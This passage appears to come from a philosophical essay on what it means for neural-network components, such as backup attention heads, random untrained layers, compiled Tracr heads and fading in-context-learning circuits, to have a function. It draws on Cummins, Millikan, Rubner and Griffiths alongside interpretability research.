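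Game theorists usually divide such a total using the Shapley value, which was devised to share winnings among players who cooperate. Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed in 2004 that researchers use it to analyse damage to brains and artificial networks. To calculate it, we add the heads one at a time, record how much each raises the score, and average each head's gains over every possible order. If A is added first, it raises the score from 0.5 to 3.0, a gain of 2.5. If A is added after B, it raises the score from 2.8 to 3.0, a gain of 0.2. Its average gain is therefore 1.35. B raises the score by 2.3 if added first and by nothing if added second, so its average gain is 1.15. The two averages add up to 2.5, the total gain from adding both heads.

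The method takes more computation as the number of heads grows. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million possible combinations, so in practice researchers would estimate the values from a sample of them.

A fair division of the score doesn't show what the heads are for, because two very different networks could produce the same table. In one, B adds 2.3 to the score only if A isn't working. In the other, the network starts from 0.5, A always adds 2.5, B always adds 2.3, and a later step caps the score at 3.0. B's Shapley value is 1.15 in both networks, but B is a spare in the first and an ordinary working part in the second, like one of a pair of kidneys.

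The average also depends on how often we assume the other head is missing. With two heads, the Shapley value gives equal weight to the cases where the other head is present and where it is absent. In ordinary use, A is never absent, so B's average contribution is zero. If A were missing on 10% of runs, B's average contribution would be 0.23. To explain why training produced B, we need to know how often A was missing during training.

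### Is a backup head for backing up?

On the causal-role account, the answer depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain how GPT-2 small still finds the right name without its name movers, a backup head's function is to copy the name in their place. The same head may have no function in explaining how the intact model finds the name, or it may lower the score.

On Rubner's account, backing up is also a function, at least in some circumstances. The absence of the name movers is a legitimate circumstance because its description doesn't mention the backups. If nearly all the backups that help in this circumstance do so by copying the name, then copying it is their function there. This holds even though the name movers are never absent outside a laboratory, because Rubner says that a part can have a function in a circumstance it has never been in. That seems generous, since it gives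 a part a function for any emergency in which parts of its type would reliably help, including emergencies that nothing in the part's past prepared it for.

The selection-history account is much harder to satisfy. It says a head has the function of backing up other heads only if training built or kept it because it made up for missing heads. It is hard to see how training could have done this if no head was ever missing. McGrath and colleagues remark that the Hydra effect protects a model against something that will never happen in use, which looks like a waste of parameters.

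Dropout would give B the missing history of filling in for A. It sets some activations to zero at random on each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. If training sometimes silenced A, B's weights would change to help when A was silent, and filling in for A would be part of the reason B has those weights. Ordinary dropout usually silences scattered activations, not whole heads, but it could still favor having more than one source of the same information.

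Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this idea, because their Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout. Their result shows only that self-repair doesn't need dropout, which may still have contributed to the backups in a model trained with it. Two heads in different models could therefore behave identically, although only one might have backing up as its function.

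Another possibility, which McGrath and colleagues label a conjecture, is that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would act as a natural form of dropout. Lan and colleagues found that many weights move in a harmful direction at any given step, but those were small changes in image classifiers, not broken attention heads. Testing the conjecture would require showing that important heads sometimes stop working during training and that the backups develop in response.

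Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is only the normal operation of a component that offsets the output of others. The linear relationships they found are good evidence against a spare component that suddenly switches on, but a component that responds gradually can also have the function of compensating. For example, the human body continually adjusts heart rate as blood pressure changes, and the function of those adjustments is to keep blood pressure steady.

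Training may also have selected backup heads for compensating on a smaller scale, since a name mover's signal can be weak on harder sentences even without ablation. If a backup head lowered the loss by contributing more on those sentences, then training selected it partly for filling in when the name movers do badly. Its much larger response to ablation would then be an extension of that function.

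It is also possible that the backups are mainly for something else. Rushing and Nanda found that a head tends to have a large direct effect on only a small share of words, so a head that does nothing in the Mary and John sentences may be useful in others. When someone donates a kidney, the remaining one does more work, but its function is still to filter the blood, not to compensate for a missing kidney. Until researchers know how the backups affected the loss during training, it is safest to use "backup head" only to describe what these heads do in an experiment.

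### When one job gets in the way of another

A healthy component can look damaged because many components carry several features. Suppose a layer of neurons stores "comma" and "medical term" as two directions with a cosine similarity of −0.2. In one sentence, the comma has a strength of 1 and the medical term has a strength of 3. A later unit that reads the comma direction gets 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. If the unit responds only to values of at least 0.5, the network fails to detect the comma.

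Rubner's exception for trade-offs seems to cover this case. The layer has a limited number of neurons, and signalling the medical term interferes with signalling the comma, much as exercise interferes with digestion. If we remove the medical term, the reading returns to 1, so the layer was able to signal commas all along.

The exception fits false alarms less well. If the similarity were +0.2, a medical term with a strength of 3 would give a reading of 0.6 on the comma direction, and the unit would respond as if a comma were present. Rubner's exception applies to a part that is *unable* to do something, but here the layer is doing something at the wrong time. It still seems wrong to call this a malfunction, because the interference comes from the same shared storage.

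We also need to keep the exception from covering too much. Compression trades accuracy for a smaller file, but saving disk space isn't one of the model's functions, so this isn't the kind of trade-off Rubner means. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A head may lose its ability to copy names because its weights now do another job, which looks like a trade-off between functions. But unlike the stomach after exercise, the head won't recover when the competing demand goes away. One could therefore limit the exception to inabilities that disappear when the competing demand does. Researchers can test this by removing the medical term from the sentence or by trying the fine-tuned head on texts that don't involve its new job.

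### The same fault in every copy

Suppose a company makes a mistake while compressing a model, and a name-copying head stops working in all million copies it sends out. This is the most extreme form of Neander's epidemic.

With no working head left, Rubner's reference class is empty, so by his definition the heads aren't malfunctioning. But if the company still has the original model on disk, that model's head does copy names. Including it in the comparison can restore the function for the whole type, which means the million other heads are malfunctioning. If an employee then deletes the original file, the other heads stop malfunctioning, although nothing about them has changed. Counting past copies as well would avoid this, but the account would then rely on history.

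On the selection-history account, every copy is malfunctioning, whether or not the original file survives. On Cummins's account, no copy is malfunctioning, and the model the company released just lacks an ability the original had.

A milder fault is harder to classify. Suppose the original head copies the right name 97% of the time and the compressed ones all do so 80% of the time. On a typicality account that compares only the released copies, 80% is normal. The selection-history account identifies what the head is for, but doesn't directly set a standard for how well the head must do it. Training may have kept the head through a long period when it was right only 80% of the time. It would be strange to say that the head was working properly then but is malfunctioning now at the same accuracy, unless the standard is its accuracy at the end of training.

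A component could also be faulty from the start. Suppose a programming error blocks one head's output throughout training, so that it never learns to do anything. On the selection-history account, a baby's defective heart has the function of pumping, even if it can't pump, because its ancestors' hearts did. The blocked head has no such ancestors, and it never did anything for training to keep. It therefore isn't malfunctioning on this account, even though the engineers would say that something had gone wrong.

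## Can a component that was never trained have a function?

The head that a programming error blocked throughout training was useless, so it is easy to accept that it never gained a function. A useful component whose weights training never changed is a harder case. Its weights may be random numbers that happen to help, or numbers that a person wrote. They could even match a trained component's weights by chance.

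### Random layers with trained embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings and the final conversion into scores for the next token. The layers in between, which contain all the attention heads and neurons, kept their random initial weights.

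The networks had two layers and were tested on four tasks. The first was to add two numbers below 199 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 199. The second was to read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and give the value for a marker repeated at the end. The third was to add two ten-digit numbers, and the fourth was to judge whether a row of up to 60 parentheses balanced. The table shows median accuracy over ten random starts. "Width" is the length of the list that the network keeps for each position.

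| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Checking parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The trained embeddings can't solve the parentheses task alone. An embedding depends only on a token and its position, so it can't compare one parenthesis with another, and the random layers must do that. The networks also solved the task when Zhong and Andreas trained only the token embeddings and the final conversion, which contain only about 8,000 numbers because the task uses only four tokens.

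In a network that found marked values, the attention patterns of two untrained heads resembled those of a trained induction circuit. The head in the first layer attended from each value to its marker, and the head in the second layer attended from the repeated marker to the correct value.

Random layers did much worse on other tasks. When memorising arbitrary facts, a small random network got 4.5% right, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, random layers of width 512 predicted the text about as well as fully trained layers of width 32. The stories they generated were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

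On Cummins's account, a part's function depends on what it can do inside a system, not on how it came to be there, so the second-layer head has the function of finding the marked value. The head couldn't do this before the embeddings changed, so it seems to have gained a function without changing itself. Zhong and Andreas, however, say that the random model can already perform the task and needs only a suitable encoding. If we take that ability as the capacity to be explained, the head had its function from the start.

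On Rubner's account, the head's function is to find the value if nearly all heads of its type that help with this task do so by finding the value. Random heads that don't help aren't counterexamples, because his reference class excludes them. Zhong and Andreas consistently got perfect accuracy from different random starts, which suggests that suitable heads are common in wide networks, but they show the attention pattern for only one.

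On the selection-history account, the head has no such function, because it would have kept the same weights whatever it did. The embeddings do have a function, which is to present tokens in a form the head can use. Similarly, selection shaped hermit crabs to live in empty snail shells, but it didn't shape the shells to protect crabs. The account also implies that if somebody overwrites the head with new random numbers and the network stops working, the head hasn't malfunctioned, though an engineer trying to repair the network would probably disagree.

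A selection theorist might still find functions in directions of the network's activity. When Zhong and Andreas examined the network that adds with a remainder, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation in activity after the first layer, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%. They call this "subspace selection" because training the embeddings steers the computation into a few directions in which the random layers already do what is needed. Training therefore selected directions by their effects, even though it couldn't change any head. The unused directions remain in the network too, so whether the selected ones gained functions depends on whether using a direction counts as retaining it.

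### Features found in random networks

Researchers usually look for directions with sparse autoencoders, and they often have a language model describe what each direction responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this procedure could tell a trained network from a random one, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For some random versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings. For another, they used the weights each model had before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so that repeated tokens had different embeddings.

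Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature after reading passages that activated it. The model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the feature was active on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear difference.

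A good score therefore isn't evidence that a feature has a function in the network's predictions. The random models predicted text very badly, so their features don't have the function of helping to predict it well under any of the three accounts. A feature may have an accurate description just because the input has a pattern. The word "Friday" enters the network with the same embedding each time, and random layers can preserve enough of that embedding for an autoencoder to find a "Friday" feature. Heap and colleagues think something like this may explain their result, but they also consider that random layers may add structure of their own.

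They did find a difference in how specific the features were. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens, which is 0 if all activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers respond to more abstract things. Features in random models tended to have lower entropy and respond to only one or a few tokens. But high entropy isn't a sign of function either, since it was consistently high in the control.

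In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In some versions they kept the feature directions at or near random values. In another they fixed the part that determines when each feature is active. These versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted the features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of whether changing features could precisely edit the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

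The editing result matters for the causal-role account. If an edit can change an answer as intended using a direction that started as random and hardly moved, its success doesn't show that the network itself uses that direction as a part. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions. One common kind of autoencoder reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered only three of the directions. Another kind recovered almost all of them, but only 43% when some directions were much rarer than others.

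Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their analysis on a randomised network. This helps to rule out features that any network would appear to have, but it doesn't show what the remaining features contribute. Researchers still need to test how those features affect the network's behaviour and check that random directions don't have the same effect.

### Keeping random weights without changing them

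A random network can also become useful if researchers remove the right connections. Zhong and Andreas report that Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) searched untrained networks and found smaller networks inside them that were about as accurate as the whole network after ordinary training. Researchers pick out such a network with a mask, which multiplies each weight by 1 to keep it or by 0 to remove it.

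Suppose we want a unit to calculate *x*₁ − *x*₂. It has three connections from each input, all with random weights.

| Connection | Random weight | Mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, first | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| *x*₁, second | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁, third | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| *x*₂, first | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂, second | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| *x*₂, third | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |

Without the mask, the unit calculates 0.5*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂, so inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.1. With the mask, it calculates *x*₁ − *x*₂ and gives the right answer, 2. The four remaining weights still have their initial values.

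There are only 64 possible masks here, so we could try them all. In a large network, researchers can give every connection a score, use gradient descent to adjust the scores instead of the weights, and remove the connections with low scores.

Masking untrained weights is much closer to Garson's example of a brain pruning its synapses than ordinary training is. Gradient descent produces new values, but a mask selects among weights that already exist side by side, keeping or removing them depending on what they do. If the mask can keep only four connections, the weights also compete for a limited resource, as Garson's revised theory requires. So on his account, a weight that never changed can have a function because the mask kept it for its effect.

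The effect depends on the other weights. The mask keeps the 0.3 because it brings the total for *x*₁ up to 1. If the first weight had been 1.0 instead of 0.7, the best mask would have removed the 0.3. The function of the second weight is therefore to add the 0.3 missing from the total, and an identical weight could have had no function if the random start had been different.

Cummins would also give the remaining weights functions, because they contribute to subtraction, regardless of why they remained. Rubner would have trouble finding anything to compare them with. Another random network has different weights in the same positions, so a good mask for it will keep different connections. If a weight is the only one of its type, everything useful it does is trivially typical of that type.

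A masked network and one with trained embeddings could contain the same random head, doing the same thing. On Garson's account, only the head in the masked network clearly has a function, because he treats a function as a reason why something is still there. Training the mask would have removed the head if it had been useless, while training the embeddings would have left it in place regardless.

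### Weights written by a person

Lindner and colleagues (2023) created Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, the program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Tracr can implement this with one attention head that attends equally to every token so far and averages a signal that is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. After "x a x b", the head outputs 2/4, or 0.5. Because the researchers know the program, they can check whether an interpretability method describes the head correctly.

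Somebody wanted the head to calculate the fraction, so it is natural to call this the head's function. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when we say the function of a trackpad is to move the cursor, we may mean that its designer or user intended it to do that. Most philosophers, though, don't think a wish alone is enough. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect an artifact's function to a *use plan*, a series of actions that uses the artifact to reach a goal. Roughly, a capacity is the artifact's function if people have good reason to believe that the plan works partly because of this capacity, and if the designers selected the artifact for it and told others about the plan.

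A selection theorist can use Millikan's concept of derived functions to explain how intentions give things functions. On her view, a person's intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. The intention can in turn give a function to something made to carry it out, much as a chameleon's new skin pattern derives its function from the mechanism that produced it. The compiled head can therefore have a function before it has run, even though training did not select it.

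These theories lead to different verdicts when the head doesn't do what its designer intended. Suppose a bug in the compiler makes the head count the first token twice, so that after "x a x b" it outputs 3/5. Millikan can say that the head's function is to calculate the correct fraction and that it has been defective from the start. On Cummins's account, its function is whatever it contributes to a capacity that the network really has, regardless of what the designer intended. Rubner could call the head defective only if there were correct heads of the same type to compare it with.

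Now suppose the compiler works but the programmer types "y" where she meant "x". The head calculates the fraction of "y"s, as the program specifies. It performs the function it gets from the compiler, which is to do what the program specifies, but not the one it gets from the programmer, which is to calculate the fraction of "x"s. It would be misleading to call the head simply broken, just as it would be to call a photocopier broken for accurately copying a spelling mistake.

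Millikan's view differs from that of Houkes and Vermaas when a component is designed to do something impossible. If someone writes a head to predict lottery numbers, Millikan's view may give it the derived function of predicting them, even though it will always fail. Houkes and Vermaas would deny that it has this function, since nobody has good reason to believe that it can predict a fair lottery. Their view seems better here, because otherwise a designer could give a component any function by believing, however unreasonably, that the component can perform it.

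Intended functions can also make an explanation of representation circular. Teleological theories of content try to explain how thoughts can be about things by appealing to functions, so, as the encyclopedia points out, these functions can't depend on somebody's thoughts. A compiled head can still represent the fraction of "x"s, but the explanation relies on a programmer who could already think about fractions. Nicholas Shea's theory usually requires evolution, learning or a contribution to survival to have stabilised what a system does, but he accepts design as an alternative source of functions.

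### A network that matches by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, and no person or process copied him from Davidson. On the selection-history account, Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, and on the standard theories of content that build on this account, he has no beliefs.

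We can imagine the same thing happening to a network. Somebody fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained model exactly. For a model with a million weights, each stored as 16 random bits, the odds are 1 in 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 4.8 million digits. But a tiny network can easily match by chance. The earlier network with two weights ended training with both at 0.5. If we choose each weight at random from the 21 values −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0, we get the trained network once in 441 attempts on average.

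If an untrained network's random weights happen to be identical to those of a trained network, then on Cummins's account each of its components has the same functions as the matching component in the trained network. On the selection-history account, none of its components has a function, although no experiment on the weights could reveal this.

Historical theorists accept this result and have several ways to make it easier to believe. Neander argues that our intuitions come from habits that work well in ordinary life. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of a design process such as natural selection, so we assign a function as soon as we see something that looks designed. This habit misleads us about Swampman's eyes, and Zhong and Andreas's random heads show that it can also mislead us about networks, because the heads' attention patterns look like the result of training.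 But training did shape the embeddings around those heads, so they aren't examples of complex order arising by luck alone.

Millikan and Neander also apply the comparison with water and H₂O to their theories of content. People once found it easy to imagine water made of something else, and we may find it just as easy to imagine Swampman having beliefs even though he couldn't have any. David Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have beliefs but says that this doesn't matter, because his theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world.

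Some critics of Papineau reply that there are actual cases like Swampman. The two-weight network is an easy case to produce for theories of function. It is a weak counterexample to a theory of beliefs, because nobody thinks a network with two weights believes anything.

On Rubner's account, Swampman's heart can have a function, as the first enzyme of its kind does. He expects people persuaded by the case to agree that the hearts of any offspring Swampman had would work the same way.

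It is unclear whether a head in the lucky network belongs to the same type as its trained twin, because Rubner's criteria cover both structure and development, and the two heads share only structure. The classification matters when the match is imperfect. Suppose one wrong weight stops a head from copying names. If the head belongs with the trained heads, it is malfunctioning, because they typically help by copying. If it is the only member of its type, it never had that function, so it isn't malfunctioning. On the selection-history account, it isn't malfunctioning in either case.

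### Can a theory of representation do without history?

Because of Swampman, some philosophers who think representation depends on function have looked for functions that don't depend on history. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) argues that the resulting theories either fail or depend on history after all. He focuses on the theories of Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay.

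Schroeder says that a part gets its function from a system that regulates it. On this view, a state of a toad's brain represents prey if the brain regulates that state to match the presence of prey. Nanay says that a part has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so a state that guides the hand towards a cup represents the cup's position if carrying information about that position would contribute to fitness.

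Nanay's definition applies to one part at a time, so it needs no reference class, which makes it attractive for a network that engineers train only once. It also allows for malfunction, since a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping if pumping would help the organism. But if we replace fitness with accurate prediction, the definition gives a random head far too many functions. Copying names would improve the network's predictions, and so would doing long division, so the head seems to have both functions even though it can do neither.

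Hundertmark's own objection is that both theories rely on *dispositions*, which are tendencies to do something in the right conditions. Schroeder's theory requires a system that would correct the representation if it failed to match the world. Nanay's requires one that would benefit the organism if the representation carried the right information. We then have to decide which conditions are the right ones.

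One option is to use the organism's actual body and surroundings. But nothing in a completely dark room would correct a person's visual states, so on Schroeder's theory those states would lose their content, even though people can hallucinate in the dark. On Nanay's theory, an animal whose breeding humans entirely control might lose its representations because nothing it does affects its fitness. Nanay thinks these representations distinguish actions from mere movements, so the animal would also lose the ability to act.

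The alternative is to ask what would happen in standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water without the film. Similarly, a visual system in the dark could keep its disposition because it would correct its states in good light, with healthy eyes and nerves. Hundertmark argues that the most plausible definition of standard conditions is that everything around the visual system is working as designed. In an organism, "as designed" refers to past selection, so the theory depends on history after all and can no longer attribute functions to Swampman's parts.

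We have the same choice with a lucky network. Suppose it has a direction that activates on texts about fire and helps it answer questions about them. If someone ablates the heads that read this direction, the direction no longer helps. If we go by the actual conditions, we would have to say that the direction stops representing fire during the ablation. We could instead define standard conditions as the network running with the weights in its file and without interference. The direction would then still represent fire during the ablation, and the definition doesn't mention selection. But if a disk error has changed the heads in the file, the damaged weights become the standard. To call them damaged, we would have to compare them with something else, most obviously the file's earlier contents.

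Hundertmark thinks the best solution is to base functions on what parts of a type do, as Piccinini does, rather than on the dispositions of one particular part. Rubner's account has the same form. A direction could then represent fire during an ablation because other directions of the same type still work. But we must again decide which directions belong to the type, and Hundertmark doubts that such theories avoid the Swampman problem.

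## What if a component's present use is not what training built it for?

Unlike a network whose weights match a trained model's by chance, most working components have a history of training, but that history may not match what they do now. Training may have shaped an attention head for a task that the network no longer relies on it to do, or engineers may have repurposed an existing head. Biologists find the same mismatches in animals.

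### By-products, new uses and vestiges

A dome that rests on four round arches leaves a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, between each pair of neighbouring arches. Spandrels are by-products, since anyone who puts a dome on arches gets them. In St Mark's in Venice they hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the builders wanted the triangles for the pictures. *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, uses them as a model and criticises biologists for breaking organisms into separate traits and inventing an advantage for each. Queller (1995) calls the article a polemic and thinks other biologists had effectively answered it. But one can reject its wider criticism and still accept that some traits, like the heart's thump, are by-products.

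An exaptation is a useful feature that selection did not build for its present use. Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced the term in *Exaptation*. One of their examples is the black heron, which stands in shallow water and spreads its wings like an umbrella, making shade that helps it see fish. Its wings seem no different from those of closely related birds that don't fish this way, so they are an exaptation for fishing. The habit of spreading them is an adaptation, because selection favoured it for catching fish. Gould and Vrba reserve "function" for what selection built a feature to do, and call the useful result of an exaptation its "effect".

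A by-product can become an exaptation. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look like a male's, and hyenas sniff each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the females' anatomy evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggest instead that it is a by-product of the male hormones that make the females large and dominant, and that hyenas later used it in greeting. In 1979 Racey and Skinner found that female spotted hyenas have as much of these hormones in their blood as males do. In the two related species they compared, females have much less than males and lack both the dominance and the anatomy. Gould and Vrba admit that this evidence doesn't prove their explanation, but they object that earlier researchers treated a present use as proof of an origin.

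A vestige is what remains of a trait that has lost its use. Animals that live in dark caves tend to evolve smaller, simpler and less effective eyes, because growing useless eyes uses resources. But Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that a vestige need not shrink. It may survive intact because it has acquired another use, or because no animal happens to have been born without it.

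### How recent must the selection be?

If a part's function is whatever made such parts spread among an animal's ancestors, then a cave animal's useless eyes are still for seeing. To avoid this, Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith count only the effects that explain why a trait has lasted until now. On this recent-history account, feathers can have the function of enabling flight even if they first spread because they kept dinosaurs warm. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) say in *Sex and Death* that flight is as relevant as warmth to why there are so many feathers in the world.

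Griffiths defines "recent" as a period long enough that, given the mutation rate and the size of the population, we would expect a trait to shrink significantly if it contributed nothing to fitness. A trait is a vestige relative to an old function if it hasn't contributed to fitness by performing that function for at least this long. For example, primates once bared their teeth in preparation for an attack. In humans, baring the teeth is vestigial relative to attacking, but it still has the function of expressing anger.

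We can apply this idea to a network trained with AdamW, which shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight loses 0.003% per step, so a weight that gets no other updates halves in about 23,000 steps. "Recent" could then mean the last 23,000 steps, or about a sixth of a run as long as Pythia's. But engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. At a tenth of the original learning rate, halving takes about 231,000 steps, which is longer than Pythia's whole run.

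Without weight decay, a component that has no effect on the loss may never shrink. Griffiths's period would then never end, so the idle component would keep its old function. That seems wrong during training but sensible afterwards. A company may use a finished model for years without updating it, and the model's heads shouldn't lose their functions just because time has passed. Training steps are therefore a better measure of "recent" than months.

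A trait can also remain useful when nothing is selecting it for that use. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, gives the example of experimenters who removed a gene called *Syk* from mice to confirm that it helps certain immune cells develop. Most of the mice died before birth or soon after, apparently because their blood vessels hadn't developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its effect on blood vessels, even though it also helps the immune system. Godfrey-Smith accepts that many claims about functions would be false if this were common. Schwartz thinks this is too much to accept, because biologists rarely know what selection has favoured recently.

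His alternative, the continuing-usefulness account, has two separate requirements. Selection must have favoured the trait for a certain effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and that effect must recently have made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. This version is easier to apply to a network. Researchers can investigate the first requirement by using records of training or repeating the training under different conditions, and the second by ablating the component at recent checkpoints.

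### What training builds and then abandons

Networks can lose an ability during training even while their loss improves. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. The dataset had 1,600 characters, with 20 images of each. Three of the eight labelled images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label, a form of in-context learning. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

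To find out which strategy a network was using, Singh and colleagues gave it sequences containing two kinds of character and randomly labelled one kind 0 and the other 1. Memorised labels don't help with this task, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose well above 50%, peaked, and then fell as training continued. Meanwhile, accuracy on sequences that required memory slowly rose, and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, using two seeds each, with similar results across seeds.

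The networks' ability to handle random labels is an example of a by-product. The labels never changed during training, so handling changed labels never lowered the loss. Copying labels did lower it, and a network that copies labels can also copy new ones. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* copying labels but only selection *of* the ability to handle a new labelling.

Singh and colleagues suspect that copying fades, even when it gives the right answer every time, because attention always spreads a little onto images that don't match. Suppose each of the three matching images scores 4 points higher than each of the other five. The share of attention on the matches is then 3*e*⁴ / (3*e*⁴ + 5), or about 97%. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.97, it always answers correctly but still has a loss of about 0.03. Memorising labels could raise the probability to 0.99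 and cut the loss to 0.01, so memorising can replace copying even if copying never gives a wrong answer.

The two strategies also seem to compete for the network's capacity. In wider networks, copying peaked higher and faded more slowly. The researchers trained some networks on sequences that only copying could solve and others on sequences that only memory could. Extra width consistently helped memory but not copying, so they think copying lasted longer in the wider networks because the two strategies competed less.

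These tests measure behaviour, so they don't show what happened to the heads that did the copying. Training may have dismantled them, left them intact but without influence, or repurposed them. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model in which a gate selects between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses memory. In a network that worked like this, copying could disappear from behaviour while the part that copies remained intact as a vestige. To identify a vestige in a real network, researchers would have to find the copying heads when copying is at its peak and follow them through later checkpoints.

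When Singh and colleagues added a moderate penalty on large weights, copying didn't fade during the time they tested, but memory sometimes did. They infer that copying needs smaller weights than memory does. The comparison with cave eyes suggests instead that penalizing useless weights should speed up the loss of an abandoned ability. Penalizing only the attention layers didn't prevent copying from fading, but penalizing only the layers of neurons, where earlier research had located stored information, made copying last longer.

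They describe the fading of copying as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, in which a network switches to a more general solution after long training. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a clean-up phase in grokking, when training removes what the network had memorised. These memorised answers resemble the eyes of cave animals more closely than the copying heads do, because they shrink after a general method has made them redundant.

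A fading component can still have a function on the recent-history account. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduces the effect in a simpler setting, where the two strategies overlap from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Copying declines during this time, but it may still be lowering the loss. Griffiths discusses a similar case, in which peaceful animals become rarer after aggressive ones arrive but still survive because they avoid injury. Avoiding injury is a function of their peaceful behaviour even as that behaviour declines.

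The strategy that replaces copying in this experiment still uses the context. The network detects which labels appear in the sequence and uses its memory to choose between them. A researcher who removed the labels from a fully trained network's input and saw its accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that it was still matching characters and copying their labels.

Fading can happen only if there is something to memorise. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every sequence has its own rule for assigning labels. Training uses 200,000 batches of 2,048 sequences, so there are about 410 million rules, too many for the network to memorise. Human language falls between this case and data that is easy to memorise, because some words are very common and many are rare. Singh and colleagues found that a moderate imbalance like this delayed both the peak and the decline of copying.

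Real language models show some evidence of fading. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models, on sentences containing random tokens. Only the rest of the sentence could indicate each random token's part of speech. Early in training, a simple classifier could often predict the part of speech from the model's activations, but by the end of training it did no better than chance.

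### Giving old components new work

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so it can reuse many existing components. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to existing circuits. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes the mechanisms that Prakash and colleagues studied as largely the old ones with improvements, such as additional attention heads. Such changes are better described as strengthening an old function than as giving a component a new one.

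The 2025 paper found larger changes in models fine-tuned on five mathematical tasks, where performance improved significantly. New circuits appeared, and the connections between components changed more than the components themselves did. We would expect this if fine-tuning connected old components in new ways, much as the heron uses ordinary wings in a new posture. When a task combined two simpler ones, the researchers could also approximate its circuit by combining the circuits for the simpler tasks. But this is only suggestive evidence of reuse, because a component can appear in two circuits without doing the same thing in both.

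We also can't assume that a model's old circuits will show what it does after fine-tuning. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B until it was always right on four tasks, then compared its circuits with those predicted by several methods. Methods that relied on the weights from before fine-tuning predicted circuits too close to the original model's and missed changes that fine-tuning had made. The circuits came from estimated causal effects, so the comparison doesn't establish exactly what each component does.

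### Does an explanation need the training history?

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticises researchers who explain a finished model without looking at how it developed. Europeans once thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was generously feeding a guest, a mistake that would have been hard to correct without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. Saphra thinks researchers tell similarly pleasing stories about networks. An attention pattern that looks meaningful may be a vestige, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training, like much of our junk DNA. She recommends repeating the analysis at several checkpoints during training.

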